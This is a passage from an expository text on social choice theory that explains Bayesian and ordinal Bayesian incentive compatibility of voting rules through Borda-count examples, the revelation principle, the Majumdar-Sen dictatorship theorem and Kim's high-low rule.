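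Both the rule and the prior have to be symmetric. Suppose the Borda count breaks ties alphabetically, and consider a voter who ranks b over a over c. If he reports honestly, a and b each win with probability 1/2. If he reports b over c over a, b's chance rises to 2/3, while a and c get 1/6 each. Ties favour a, which gives him a reason to rank it last, and he gains by doing so if a is worth less than 1/2 to him. To fix this, Kim relabels the alternatives at random, applies the rule and then restores the original labels. With alphabetical tie-breaking, this amounts to an even draw among the tied alternatives.

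Even when a rule passes the test, a voter may gain by lying if she sees another voter's ballot first. If voter 2 has already announced c over b over a, only the last row of the table matters, and voter 1 lies whenever u exceeds 1/2. Roger Myerson's Nobel lecture, *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory* (2007), gives a similar case from trade. A mediator sets the terms of a sale after a seller and a buyer each report what the object is worth to them, which is $0 or $80 for the seller and $20 or $100 for the buyer. A seller who values it at $0 expects to gain $33.33 whether he admits this or claims $80, so he has no reason to lie. If he learns that the buyer has reported $100, however, lying brings him an expected $66.67 and honesty only $50.

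### Beliefs that make the lie pay

Suppose the rule is still the Borda count with even tie-breaking, but voter 1 is now almost sure that voter 2 ranks a last, and considers b over c over a and c over b over a equally likely. Only the fourth and sixth rows of the table still matter. In the fourth row, b wins whether voter 1 reports honestly or lies. In the sixth, an honest report produces a three-way tie, while the lie elects b.

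Honesty thus gives interim probabilities of about 1/6 for a, 2/3 for b and 1/6 for c, while the lie gives b for certain. The expected payoff is 1/6 + 2u/3 from honesty and u from the lie, so lying is better for voter 1 when u exceeds 1/2. By lying, he gives up a small chance of his favourite to remove an equal chance of his worst alternative, which benefits him if he prefers b to an even bet between a and c.

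Kim's version of the example gives each of voter 2's other four rankings a small probability ε. With the rows of the table weighted accordingly, lying gives a higher expected payoff than telling the truth when u > 1/2 + 3ε. This threshold is 0.53 when ε = 0.01 and 0.8 when ε = 0.1. It reaches 1 only at ε = 1/6, where all six rankings are equally likely. So if a is even slightly less popular than in the symmetric case, some voters who rank a over b over c have a reason to lie.

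In Kim's example both voters draw their types from this same distribution, so a voter who ranks a first is unusual. The rule still violates BIC, which must hold for each type separately, however rare. Kikuchi and Koriyama's definition allows exceptions only on a set of types with probability zero.

Plurality voting, where each voter names one alternative and the most-named wins, is Bayesian incentive compatible under both priors. With two voters, it elects the alternative that both name, or picks between their two choices with equal probability if they disagree. This is the same as a random dictatorship with equal chances, which is strategyproof.

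BIC is therefore a property of a rule and a prior together. Dasgupta, Hammond and Maskin (1979) point out in *The Implementation of Social Choice Rules* that a planner who relies on expected utility has to know what the participants believe about one another, whereas a planner using a strategyproof rule only has to know that they pursue their own interests.

### The step of the proof that averaging removes

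The first step in the two-voter proof of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem is to show that voter 2 always gets the best alternative in his option set, and the later steps build on this result.

The Borda count for two voters, with ties settled by voter 1's ranking, is a rule without lotteries that shows how the step fails. If voter 1 reports a over b over c and voter 2 truthfully reports c over b over a, all three tie and a wins, as with alphabetical tie-breaking. Voter 2 prefers b to a and can make b win by reporting b over c over a, so the rule is not strategyproof.

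Before he knows voter 1's ballot, voter 2 has to consider what the same lie would do against the other five rankings. It changes nothing against four of them. But if voter 1 ranks a over c over b, an honest ballot elects c, voter 2's favourite, while the lie produces a three-way tie, which a wins because voter 1 ranks it first. If b is worth u to voter 2, the lie gains him u against one ranking and loses him 1 against another. When all six rankings are equally likely, lying lowers his average payoff by (1 − u)/6.

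No other lie helps either. When voter 2 is honest, his best, middle and worst alternatives have interim probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, and a false ballot only assigns these probabilities to the alternatives in a different order. The same holds for voter 1, with probabilities of 5/6, 1/6 and 0. The rule is therefore BIC for every utility function. Every alternative can win, and neither voter is a dictator. Voter 2's best alternative wins only half the time, and voter 1's best loses when he reports a over b over c and voter 2 reports b over c over a, since b then wins. Under this prior, judging a report by its average result is enough to avoid the theorem's conclusion, even though the rule uses no lotteries and voters report only rankings.

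The proof fails at its first step. When voter 1 reports a over b over c, voter 2 can make a or b win, but not c. Under a strategyproof rule, he could either make only a win or make any of the three win.

The escape from the theorem depends on how likely voter 2 thinks each of the two cases is. Suppose voter 2 believes that voter 1 reports a over b over c with probability p and a over c over b with probability r. Voter 2 gains by lying when pu > r. If p and r are equal, no voter with u below 1 gains, but if p is even slightly larger, a voter with u close enough to 1 does. Majumdar and Sen (2004) show in *Ordinally Bayesian Incentive Compatible Voting Rules* that this sensitivity to beliefs is general. Many rules are OBIC under uniform priors, but only dictatorships are under generic independent priors.

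### The revelation principle

A BIC rule asks voters for their types and makes honesty an equilibrium, so no voter expects to gain by lying if the others are honest. Real elections use ballots that cannot express a full type, and voters often cast them strategically. A theorem about truthful rules still applies to such elections because of the revelation principle. If a voting procedure produces certain outcomes when every voter responds optimally to the others, some BIC rule produces the same outcomes when everyone is honest.

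Approval voting with two voters and three alternatives is an example. All rankings are equally likely, ties are broken evenly, and each voter's value u for his middle alternative is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. A voter who ranks a over b over c can approve a alone or both a and b. If the other voter approves only his favourite with probability p, and his two best alternatives otherwise, then approving a alone is better when u is below (5 − p)/(7 − 2p). In an equilibrium where both voters use the same threshold, p equals that threshold, so 2p² − 8p + 5 = 0 and p is about 0.775. Each voter then approves his second choice only if his u is above this threshold.

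We can turn this equilibrium into a truthful rule by asking voters for their utilities and filling in their approval ballots for them. The rule always approves a voter's reported favourite, and it also approves his second choice if he reports a utility above 0.775 for it. If a voter with u = 0.6 reported 0.9, the rule would approve two alternatives for him. He could have cast that ballot himself under approval voting, but his expected payoff would have been lower than from approving only his favourite. The truthful rule is therefore BIC and elects the same alternatives as the original equilibrium.

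The general proof follows the same pattern. Suppose that in some equilibrium a voter of type t sends the message m(t), which could be a ballot or a plan for several rounds of voting. The new rule takes a reported type t′ and sends m(t′) on the voter's behalf. Reporting t′ instead of t has the same effect as sending m(t′) instead of m(t) in the original procedure, which cannot raise the voter's expected payoff in equilibrium.

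Gibbard's 1973 proof for game forms used this construction for dominant strategies, and the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences credits him with the first version of the principle. In the late 1970s and early 1980s several economists, including Myerson as well as Dasgupta and colleagues, independently extended it to Bayesian equilibrium. The Brown University notes explain that the principle helps in impossibility proofs, because if no BIC rule produces a given pattern of outcomes, no other procedure can produce it in equilibrium, however elaborate its ballots. Researchers can therefore search for the best voting procedure among BIC rules alone.

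The designer of the truthful version may need to know more than the designer of the procedure it replaces. Someone can run approval voting without knowing anything about the voters' beliefs, but the threshold of 0.775 depends on the prior and would change with it. The revelation principle also guarantees only that honesty is one equilibrium of the new rule, and voters might settle on another. For this reason, Hammond (1993), in *A Revelation Principle for (Boundedly) Bayesian Rationalizable Strategies*, cautions that the principle gives a necessary condition for achieving an outcome, not a sufficient one.

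## Voting by rankings when truth must pay for every utility function

Bayesian incentive compatibility depends on the voters' utility functions as well as their beliefs. An organiser who collects only rankings does not know those functions, and may therefore want honesty to be best on average for every utility function that agrees with a voter's ranking. D’Aspremont and Peleg introduced this condition, called ordinal Bayesian incentive compatibility (OBIC), in their 1988 paper *Ordinal Bayesian Incentive Compatible Representations of Committees*.

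### From utility functions to probabilities

OBIC seems to require a separate check for each of infinitely many utility functions, but a short list of probabilities is enough. Suppose that a voter ranks m alternatives and that his k-th best is worth u_k to him. Let Q_k be the interim probability that one of his k best alternatives wins if he reports honestly, and let R_k be the same probability after some false report. Honesty then raises his expected payoff by

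> (u_1 − u_2)(Q_1 − R_1) + (u_2 − u_3)(Q_2 − R_2) + … + (u_{m−1} − u_m)(Q_{m−1} − R_{m−1}).

The formula splits the voter's payoff into parts. He always gets at least u_m, and he gains a further u_k − u_{k+1} whenever one of his k best alternatives wins, which happens with probability Q_k or R_k.

All the steps are positive, so if Q_k is at least R_k for every k, the sum cannot be negative and the voter cannot gain by lying, whatever his utility function. If R_j exceeds Q_j for some j, a voter who values his j best alternatives at almost 1 and the rest at almost 0 gains by lying, because little besides that step matters to him. OBIC therefore holds exactly when the honest interim probabilities first-order stochastically dominate those from every false report.

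The Borda count with equally likely rankings and evenly broken ties only just passes this test. A voter who swaps their two best alternatives doesn't change the chance that the worst one wins. If the swap lowered that chance even slightly, voters who value their top two almost equally would gain from it, however much it reduced their favourite's chance of winning.

d’Aspremont and Peleg also prove that a rule is strategyproof if it is OBIC under all possible beliefs, since a voter may be certain how the others will vote. OBIC is weaker than strategyproofness only for a designer who restricts the beliefs.

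### Committees with a chair

d'Aspremont and Peleg wanted voting rules that reproduce a given distribution of power in a committee. They describe a committee by its winning coalitions, the groups that can settle a matter when their members agree. A rule represents the committee if an alternative wins for certain whenever all members of a winning coalition rank it first, and no other group has this power over every alternative.

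With three or more alternatives, a strategyproof representation exists only if one winning coalition is contained in all the others. The rule can then pick a member of that coalition at random and choose that member's favourite alternative. A three-member committee that decides by majority has no such representation. Neither does a committee in which a chair needs the support of at least one of two colleagues, because the chair can win with either one and neither of these coalitions contains the other.

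For the committee with a chair, d'Aspremont and Peleg construct an OBIC rule that singles out one alternative, a, in advance.

1. If the chair ranks some other alternative first, that alternative wins.
2. If the chair ranks a first, the rule compares a with his second choice. If at least one colleague prefers a, then a wins.
3. If both colleagues prefer the chair's second choice, it wins with a probability α, and otherwise a wins. The value of α may depend on which alternative the second choice is.

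The colleagues can influence only a choice between two alternatives, so neither gains by lying. A chair who does not rank a first gets his favourite. A chair who ranks a first, however, might misreport his second choice to make a more likely to win. Suppose he thinks there is a 0.2 probability that both colleagues prefer b to a, and a 0.4 probability that both prefer c to a. If α were always 1, a would win with probability 0.6 if he named c and 0.8 if he named b. A chair who ranks a over c over b would therefore name b unless he valued c at 1/2 or more.

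The rule removes this temptation by setting α to 1 for b and to 1/2 for c, so that a loses with probability 0.2 either way. The chair then does best to name his true second choice, since he gets it when a loses. The construction works in any committee with at least one veto player, a member of every winning coalition, as long as that player's beliefs about the others do not depend on his own ranking.

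Without lotteries, α would have to be 0 or 1. The condition 0.2α(b) = 0.4α(c) then forces both values to be 0, which makes the chair a dictator. d'Aspremont and Peleg use this argument to prove a result for a chair with unequal beliefs and colleagues who know everyone's ranking. In that setting, no OBIC rule without lotteries both represents the committee and never picks an alternative that a winning coalition would unanimously replace.

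Even lotteries do not always help if nobody has a veto. Suppose there are three voters, and any two form a majority. Voter 1 ranks a over b over c, voter 2 ranks c over a over b, and voter 3 ranks b over c over a. Each is nearly sure of the others' rankings and gets a payoff of 1 from his favourite alternative, almost 1 from his middle one and 0 from his worst. At this profile, some alternative must have at least a one-third chance. If it is c, voter 1 can expect little more than 2/3 by reporting his true ranking. If he ranks b first instead, he and voter 3 form a majority for b, which gives him almost 1. The same argument applies to a and b, so no rule that represents this committee is BIC for these voters.

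### When all rankings are equally likely

Majumdar and Sen asked the question without a committee structure, for rules that always pick a single alternative. They proved that with an independent and uniform prior, a rule is OBIC if it has two properties:

- **Neutrality.** If everyone relabels the alternatives on his ballot in the same way, the winner changes its label in that way too.
- **Elementary monotonicity.** If b wins and one voter moves b up by one place on his ballot, b still wins.

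The proof has two parts. The first is the symmetry argument that Kim uses for the Borda count. It works for any neutral rule, because relabelling the alternatives turns each profile of the others' ballots into another that is equally likely. A false report therefore only changes which alternative gets which probability from a fixed list.

By elementary monotonicity, that list is in descending order. If a voter ranks a directly above b and then swaps them, b still wins against every profile of other ballots that it won against before. So the alternative in place k is at least as likely to win as the one in place k + 1. An honest ballot therefore gives the voter's k best alternatives the k highest probabilities on the list, for every k.

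Many familiar rules, including plurality voting and the Borda count, satisfy both conditions if a fixed voter's ranking settles ties. Mishra (2014), in *A Foundation for Dominant Strategy Voting Mechanisms*, notes that elementary monotonicity also holds for rules such as Copeland's, which compares the alternatives in pairs and picks the one that beats all the others if there is one.

The theorem assumes that all rankings are possible. As Mishra points out, a neutral and monotone rule may lose the OBIC property if some rankings cannot occur, even if the remaining ones are equally likely. Suppose that a, b and c lie on a line in that order, so that only the rankings abc, bac, bca and cba can occur, where abc means a over b over c, and that these four are equally likely. Two voters use the Borda count, and voter 1's ranking settles ties. If voter 2 truthfully reports abc, a wins with probability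 1/4, b with 1/2 and c with 1/4. If he reports bac instead, a wins with probability 1/4 and b with 3/4. The lie is better for every utility function with the ranking abc, because it shifts probability from c to b. The alternatives are not symmetric in this example, since b can never come last.

Kim also gives a result about efficiency. He calls an ordinal rule ordinally efficient if no other ordinal rule gives every voter a higher ex ante expected payoff, where rules may use lotteries. In his neutral environment, the distribution of a voter's utilities for his first, second and later choices does not depend on his ranking.

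The designer can randomise between any two rules, so the achievable payoffs form a convex set, and each ordinally efficient rule maximises some weighted sum of the voters' expected payoffs. Because the designer sees only rankings, he can estimate the value of a voter's k-th choice only by its average. The best rule is therefore a scoring rule, which gives each voter's k-th choice points equal to the voter's weight times this average and selects the alternative with the most points.

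With equal weights and second choices worth 1/2 on average, this is the Borda count. If voter 2's second choice is instead worth 2/3 on average, his ballot awards 1, 2/3 and 0 points, while voter 1's awards 1, 1/2 and 0. When voter 1 reports abc and voter 2 reports cba, b then wins with 7/6 points against 1 each for a and c, whereas all three tie under the Borda count. The interim probabilities that a voter's first, second and third choices win are 2/3, 1/3 and 0 for voter 1, and 1/2, 1/2 and 0 for voter 2. Neither list increases from one choice to the next, so neither voter gains by lying.

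Kim proves that for every ordinally efficient rule there is a BIC ordinal rule that gives each voter the same ex ante payoff. The original rule can fail to be BIC only because of how it breaks ties, and relabelling the alternatives at random fixes this, as it did for the Borda count. In a neutral environment, requiring BIC therefore does not reduce the efficiency achievable with ordinal rules, although some cardinal rules do better.

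### Why unequal probabilities remove the slack

These results need equal probabilities. Consider again the Borda count for two voters, with all six rankings possible and voter 1's ranking breaking ties. Let p and r be the probabilities that voter 1 reports abc and acb. If p exceeds r, a voter 2 who ranks cba and values b highly enough gains by reporting bca, so OBIC requires p to be at most r. If r exceeds p, a voter 2 who ranks bca and values c highly enough gains by reporting cba, so OBIC also requires r to be at most p. Therefore p and r must be equal.

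Bhargava, Majumdar and Sen (2011), in *Incentive-Compatible Voting Rules with Positively Correlated Beliefs*, use a similar example to explain why independence matters. With an independent prior, both types of voter 2 hold the same beliefs. If beliefs varied with the voter's own ranking, p and r would differ between the two types, and both inequalities could hold strictly.

Majumdar and Sen's negative theorem extends this observation to all rules without lotteries when the prior is generic, meaning that no two sets of the others' reports have the same probability.

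Suppose there are at least three alternatives and every ranking is possible. Then any deterministic, unanimous rule that is OBIC under some generic independent prior is a dictatorship.

Majumdar and Sen proved this by induction on the number of voters. Mishra's proof, given below, shows that the rule must be strategyproof and then applies the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem.

**1. A swap affects only the two alternatives involved.** Let P be a ranking with a directly above b, and let P′ be the same ranking with a and b swapped. For every k except the position of a in P, the k best alternatives form the same set under both rankings. A voter with ranking P must not gain by reporting P′, so the winner is at least as likely to be in this set after the report P as after P′. A voter with ranking P′ must not gain by reporting P, so the reverse also holds, and the two probabilities are equal. Subtracting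 the probabilities of consecutive sets shows that every alternative other than a and b has the same interim probability after both reports.

Under a generic prior, two sets of ballots with the same probability must be the same set. So each alternative other than a and b wins against exactly the same ballots whether the voter reports P or P′, and the condition on averages becomes a condition on every profile.

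**2. If everyone prefers a to b, then b cannot win.** Suppose b wins. Let each voter move a up to first place, one swap at a time. None of these swaps involves b, so b still wins by step 1. But everyone now ranks a first, so b's win contradicts unanimity.

**3. The rule satisfies elementary monotonicity.** Suppose b wins when voter i ranks a directly above b. After he swaps them, the winner is a or b by step 1, so we only need to rule out a. With two voters, the other voter must prefer b to a, because otherwise both would prefer a to b, and b could not have won. After the swap both prefer b to a, so a cannot win.

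With three or more voters, some of the others may prefer a and some b, and the argument then requires a third alternative, c. Let group A contain the other voters who rank a above b, and group B those who rank b above a. We first move c to the bottom of every ballot, using moves like those below, without changing either of the two winners. Then b wins at every profile in the following sequence.

| Voter i | Group A | Group B | Why b wins |
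|---|---|---|---|
| abc | abc | bac | Starting point |
| acb | acb | bac | The winner is b or c, and everyone prefers a to c |
| cab | cab | bca | No swap involved b |
| cba | cab | bca | The winner is a or b, and everyone prefers c to a |
| cba | acb | bca | No swap involved b |
| bca | abc | bca | The winner is b or c, and everyone prefers b to c |
| bac | abc | bac | No swap involved b |

The only difference between the first and last rows is that voter i has swapped a and b. The winner is b in both. If there are more than three alternatives, any one other than a and b can serve as c.

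**4. No voter gains by lying.** Fix the other ballots. Suppose x wins if a voter reports his true ranking P, and a false report P′ elects some y that he prefers to x. Let S be P with y moved to the top. Going from P to S moves y only past alternatives that he prefers to x, so no swap involves x, and x still wins. Going from P′ to S moves y to the top, so y still wins by step 3, and then reorders the alternatives below y, which does not affect y. So both x and y win at S, which is impossible.

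The rule is therefore strategyproof and unanimous, so by the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem it is a dictatorship. Under the uniform prior, non-dictatorial rules are possible because a voter's gains from lying at some profiles can be offset by losses at others. A generic prior rules out this compensation, at least when the rule uses no lotteries and honesty must be best for every utility function.

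### Restricted rankings and a perverse rule

This proof uses unanimity only in steps 2 and 3. Mishra (2016), in *Ordinal Bayesian incentive compatibility in restricted domains*, assumes elementary monotonicity instead. He proves that under a generic independent prior, a rule without lotteries is OBIC and satisfies elementary monotonicity if and only if it is strategyproof. This holds even when some rankings cannot occur, provided that every rule under which no voter can gain by swapping neighbouring alternatives is strategyproof. Preferences along a line, where each voter has an ideal point, meet this condition.

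Hervé Moulin showed in 1980 that the strategyproof, unanimous and anonymous rules on a line pick the median of the voters' favourites and some additional fixed points. Mishra's theorem implies that weakening strategyproofness to OBIC allows no other unanimous and anonymous rules, unless they violate elementary monotonicity.

Unanimity alone does not guarantee this. In Mishra's counterexample, three voters choose between a and b. If they all agree, the rule picks their common favourite, and otherwise it picks the alternative with fewer votes. If voter 1 prefers a and reports it, a wins exactly when the other two agree, because the vote is unanimous if they both report a, and a is the minority choice if they both report b. If he reports b instead, a wins exactly when the other two disagree. Honesty is therefore best for him as long as the others are at least as likely to agree as to disagree.

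Let p1, p2 and p3 be the probabilities that the three voters prefer a. The condition for voter 1 is

> (1 − 2p2)(1 − 2p3) ≥ 0,

and the conditions for the others have the same form. They all hold if the three probabilities are all below 1/2 or all above it. Mishra gives 0.49, 0.47 and 0.43 as a generic example, in which each voter gets his favourite with a probability between 50.06 and 50.42 per cent if he is honest. The rule is not strategyproof, because a voter who knew that the other two disagreed would report the opposite of what he wants.

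A generic prior leaves slack here because a swap involves both alternatives, so there is no third alternative whose probability has to stay the same. OBIC therefore imposes only an inequality, which many priors satisfy strictly. Mishra extends the example to three voters and three alternatives on a line, where the middle alternative can never come last and some of the moves in the table are therefore unavailable. The rule again violates elementary monotonicity, since a voter who moves an alternative up can make it lose. Few committees would adopt such a rule, and it is mainly useful for showing which assumptions the theorem needs.

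### Lotteries under generic priors

Allowing lotteries is a more useful way around the impossibility. Majumdar and Roy (2021), in *Ordinally Bayesian incentive compatible probabilistic voting rules*, prove that with two voters there are anonymous and ex post efficient lottery rules that are OBIC under a generic prior and are not random dictatorships. If the rule must also be neutral, only random dictatorships qualify when there are three alternatives, but other rules also qualify when there are four or more, unless the prior satisfies additional conditions.

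The rule for the committee with a chair shows why step 1 of the proof fails when lotteries are allowed. Under a generic prior, different sets of ballots have different probabilities, such as 0.2 and 0.4. A rule without lotteries cannot make these equal, but a rule with lotteries can choose an alternative with probability 1/2 on the second set, which reduces 0.4 to 0.2. Two reports can then give the alternative the same interim probability even though it wins against different ballots.

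The weights have to fit the prior exactly. If the chair thought that both colleagues preferred c to a with probability 0.41, the rule would have to lower α for c from 1/2 to 20/41. If it kept 1/2, some chairs who rank a first, c second and b third would name b as their second choice.

*The structure of (local) ordinal Bayesian incentive compatible random rules* (Karmokar and Roy, 2020) shows that if a unanimous lottery rule for three or more alternatives is not a random dictatorship, the priors under which it is OBIC form a set of measure zero. A prior drawn at random from a continuous distribution would therefore have zero probability of being in that set.

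This does not contradict Majumdar and Roy, whose result concerns a rule fixed before the prior is known. Such a rule fails to be OBIC for almost every prior, but a designer who knows the prior first may be able to fit a rule to it. *Some further results on random OBIC rules* (Karmokar, Majumdar and Roy, 2024) identifies a class of priors, including generic ones, for which this can be done. For each prior in the class, there is an OBIC rule that gives some probability to compromise candidates.

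The order makes no difference for rules without lotteries, because there are only finitely many of them. Each unanimous rule other than a dictatorship fails for all priors outside a set of measure zero, and the union of finitely many such sets still has measure zero. A single generic prior can therefore rule out all of them. There are infinitely many lottery rules, so the union of their exceptional sets can include every prior. Karmokar and colleagues find that the random dictatorship result holds again, under a suitable generic condition, when a rule may use only a finite range of lotteries.

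### How much the word "generic" excludes

Suppose there are two voters and three alternatives, and a voter's six possible rankings have probabilities of 30, 25, 20, 12, 8 and 5 per cent. This prior is not generic, because the rankings with 25 and 5 per cent have the same total probability as the one with 30. Probabilities of 69, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1 per cent are generic, because no two different groups of rankings have the same total.

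The uniform prior is not generic, and with three or more voters neither is any prior that gives two voters the same distribution. If voters 2 and 3 draw their rankings from the same distribution, voter 2 reporting abc and voter 3 reporting cba is exactly as likely as the reverse. The theorem therefore does not cover an election in which the organiser has no information that distinguishes one voter from another, and that case needs a separate argument. The excluded priors still form a set of measure zero, because each exclusion corresponds to an exact equation between probabilities.

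Majumdar and Sen conclude that the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem is robust. On this reading, the positive results for uniform priors depend on a coincidence. Halpern, Li and Procaccia, in *Strategyproof Voting under Correlated Beliefs*, call these examples "extremely brittle" because a slight change in beliefs restores the impossibility. An organiser never knows the voters' beliefs exactly, so he cannot rely on a rule that requires them to satisfy an exact equality. Karmokar and Roy argue similarly that an organiser who regards all priors as equally likely can ignore, when calculating expected welfare, a rule that works only on a set of priors of measure zero.

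One can object that priors are not random draws. A uniform prior expresses the judgement that there is no reason to expect one ranking more than another, and a common distribution expresses the judgement that there is no reason to expect voters to differ. Organisers may have good reasons for both. The measure-zero result also does not show how much a voter gains by lying when the equality nearly holds.

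In the Borda example, suppose that p is 0.18 and r is 0.16, whereas both would be 1/6 under the uniform prior. Voter 2 gains by lying only if he values his second choice at more than 0.16/0.18 (about 0.89) times his first, and his expected gain is at most 0.02. The rule still fails OBIC, because the condition must hold for every utility function, including those of voters who are almost indifferent between their two best alternatives.

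For other voters, the rule tolerates small errors in the prior. Under the uniform prior, a voter whose second choice is worth between 0.2 and 0.8 loses at least 1/30 of the utility difference between his best and worst outcomes by reporting any false ranking. If each of the six probabilities is within half a percentage point of 1/6, this loss changes by at most 0.03, which is less than 1/30, so the rule remains BIC for all such voters even though almost all of these priors are generic. The negative theorem therefore applies to an organiser who wants honesty from every possible voter with a given ranking, but one who can rule out near-indifference has some room for error about beliefs.

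## Rules that respond to strength of preference

A voter who ranks a over b over c may value b almost as much as a, or hardly more than c. A rule that collects only rankings gives both kinds of voter the same interim probabilities, and OBIC requires that neither can raise their expected utility by reporting a different ranking. When ballots report utilities, the rule can give the two voters different probabilities. BIC then requires only that each type's expected utility be at least as high from its true report as from any other.

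### Choosing from a menu

Suppose that the prior is independent and that everyone else votes honestly. Each report a voter could make gives him a lottery over the alternatives, namely its interim probabilities, so voting amounts to choosing from a menu of lotteries. A rule is BIC exactly when each type's honest report gives a lottery that this type likes at least as much as any other on the menu.

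A dictator's menu has one certain outcome for each alternative. Everyone else's menu has a single lottery, which is an even draw if the dictator's rankings are all equally likely. Under the Borda count with two voters, three alternatives and equally likely rankings, each voter's menu has six lotteries, one for each order in which the probabilities 23/36, 11/36 and 2/36 can be assigned to the alternatives.

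A designer cannot choose each voter's menu separately, because the group gets a single alternative. The average of a voter's interim probability of alternative a over all his types is the overall chance that a wins, which must be the same for every voter.

An example by Ehlers and colleagues avoids this complication by having only one voter. He ranks a over b over c, with utilities of 1, u and 0, and reports a value s for b, which may or may not be the true u. The rule then draws

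- a with probability 1/2 − s²/4,
- b with probability s/2,
- c with probability 1/2 − s/2 + s²/4.

His expected payoff is 1/2 − s²/4 + us/2. An honest report, s = u, gives 1/2 + u²/4, which exceeds the payoff from any other report s by (u − s)²/4. A voter with u = 0.6, for example, expects 0.59 if he reports honestly and 0.55 if he claims to value b as much as a.

The voter does best to report honestly here. If he raises his report slightly above s, each percentage point of probability that b gains takes s points from a and 1 − s points from c. The extra point of b is worth u to him, and the lost part of a is worth s. Raising his report therefore helps him until it reaches u and hurts him after that.

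Under any BIC rule, a voter who reports a higher value for his second choice can raise its chance of winning only by giving up some chance of his favourite, much as a buyer gives up money in a market. If a voter with the ranking abc values the alternatives at 1, u and 0, a lottery that gives a probability q_a and b probability q_b is worth q_a + u·q_b to him. When a voter prefers a lottery with a higher q_b, any voter with the same ranking and a higher u prefers it too. The interim probability of b therefore cannot fall as u rises. If it rises, the interim probability of a must fall, since otherwise voters with a lower u would make the same report.

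The example is wasteful with a single voter, because the rule could just pick a. With several voters, the lotteries come from each voter's uncertainty about the other ballots, and such a menu can raise everyone's expected payoff.

Menus can also help a designer who cares only about rankings. Carroll (2018), in *On mechanisms eliciting ordinal preferences*, gives an example with one voter whose ranking of four alternatives is adbc, bcad or abcd. The designer wants an even draw between a and d for the first ranking and an even draw between b and c for the second, and accepts either draw for the third. Letting the voter choose between the two draws achieves this. If the voter can report only a ranking, the designer has to fix one draw for abcd. If he fixes the draw between a and d, a voter who values a, b, c and d at 1, 0.9, 0.8 and 0 expects 0.5 from reporting truthfully, but could expect 0.85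 by reporting bcad. If he fixes the other draw, a voter with values of 1, 0.2, 0.1 and 0 expects 0.15, but could expect 0.5 by reporting adbc.

### A rule with high and low reports

Kim constructs a BIC rule that uses strength of preference to improve on the Borda count. There are two voters and three alternatives, all rankings are equally likely, and each voter's u is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, independently of everything else. Each voter reports a ranking and whether his u is high (at least 1/√2, about 0.707) or low.

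A voter's favourite gets 1 point and his last choice gets 0. He also reports whether he is in the high or low group, and his second choice gets that group's average u, which is about 0.854 for high and 0.354 for low. The alternative with the most points wins, and a random draw with equal odds breaks ties.

When voter 1 reports abc, the result differs from the Borda count only against two of voter 2's six rankings:

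- **Voter 2 reports bac.** The Borda count has a tie between a and b. Under the high-low rule, if one voter reports high and the other low, the one who reports low gets his favourite. If both make the same report, there is an even draw between a and b.
- **Voter 2 reports cba.** The Borda count has a three-way tie. Under the high-low rule, the compromise b wins if at least one voter reports high, and otherwise there is an even draw between a and c.

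If voter 1 reports high, a wins when voter 2's ranking is abc, acb or cab. It also wins half the time when voter 2's ranking is bac and voter 2 reports high, as 29.3 per cent of bac voters do. b wins in all other cases. The interim probability of a is therefore (3 + 0.146)/6, or about 0.524. The table gives the full results, with the Borda count for comparison.

| Report | Favourite wins | Second choice wins | Last choice wins |
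|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0.524 | 0.476 | 0 |
| Low | 0.667 | 0.274 | 0.059 |
| Borda count | 0.639 | 0.306 | 0.056 |

By reporting high, a voter gives up some of his chance of his favourite and eliminates the risk of his last choice. Whether this is worthwhile depends on u, and the two situations above show where the line falls. Against bac, a high report moves a probability of 1/2 from a to b, whatever voter 2 says about his strength of preference. This costs (1 − u)/2. Against cba, it matters only if voter 2 reports low, which has probability 1/√2. It then replaces the draw between a and c with b and gains u − 1/2. The two effects balance when

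> (1 − u)/2 = (u − 1/2)/√2,

and the solution is u = 1/√2. So the voter at the cut-off is indifferent, those above it prefer to report high, and those below it prefer to report low.

No one gains by misreporting his ranking either. As under the Borda count, a false ranking only reassigns the probabilities in a row of the table, and both rows decrease from left to right.

### How much the rule gains

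The natural measure of performance is the sum of the two voters' expected payoffs before they know their types. Under a dictatorship, the dictator gets 1. The other voter gets each of his three alternatives a third of the time and expects 1/2, so the total is 3/2, or 108/72. Under the Borda count, each voter expects 23/36 + 11/72 = 57/72, for a total of 114/72. Under the high-low rule, each voter expects 13/16, for a total of 117/72.

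| Rule | Total expected payoff |
|---|---|
| Dictatorship, or a draw between two dictators | 108/72 |
| Approval voting, in its symmetric equilibrium | about 111.8/72 |
| Borda count | 114/72 |
| High-low rule | 117/72 |

The gain of 3/72 over the Borda count comes from the two situations where the rules differ. When the voters agree on the worst alternative but not on the best, the average total payoff rises from 1.5 to about 1.604. When their rankings are opposite, it rises from 1 to about 1.146. Each situation has probability 1/6, so the overall gain is 0.25/6. No rule could achieve more than 118/72, even if voters were always honest.

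Adding the two voters' payoffs assumes that their utilities are comparable, which normalising does not ensure. The comparison with the Borda count does not need this assumption, because each voter expects to gain from the change. The voters have the same distribution of types and the rule treats them alike, so each expects to gain 1.5/72.

The gain remains even after the voters learn their types. The low lottery is better than the Borda count for every voter with u below 0.89, and the high lottery is better for every voter with u above 0.67. Since each voter gets the lottery he prefers, every type expects to do better than under the Borda count. A fixed dictator would lose from the change, since he already gets his favourite every time.

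Approval voting also lets voters show how much they like their second choice, but it does worse than the Borda count here because a second choice gets either a full point or nothing. For instance, if the two voters have the rankings abc and bca and both approve only their favourites, a wins half the time, although b is better for them together.

Like other rules that depend on averaging, the high-low rule is not strategyproof. Suppose voter 1 has the ranking abc and u = 0.6, and has seen voter 2 report cba and low. An honest report leads to a draw between a and c, worth 0.5 to him, while a high report gets him b, worth 0.6.

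The cut-off also has to fit the prior. Let q be the probability that the other voter reports low. The voter who is indifferent between the two reports has u = (1 + q)/(1 + 2q), which equals 1/√2 only if q = 1/√2. Suppose that voters tend to like their second choices more than the designer thinks, so that only half of them have a u below 0.707. The indifferent voter then has u = 0.75, and those with a u between 0.707 and 0.75 gain by reporting low. They gain at most 0.0072 of the difference between their best and worst outcomes, but the rule is no longer BIC. Azrieli, Jain and Kim (2025), in *Anonymous voting in a heterogeneous society*, make the same point about cardinal rules for two alternatives: the BIC conditions are sensitive to the distributions of utilities, which the designer and all the voters have to know.

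### Ballots with a choice of scores

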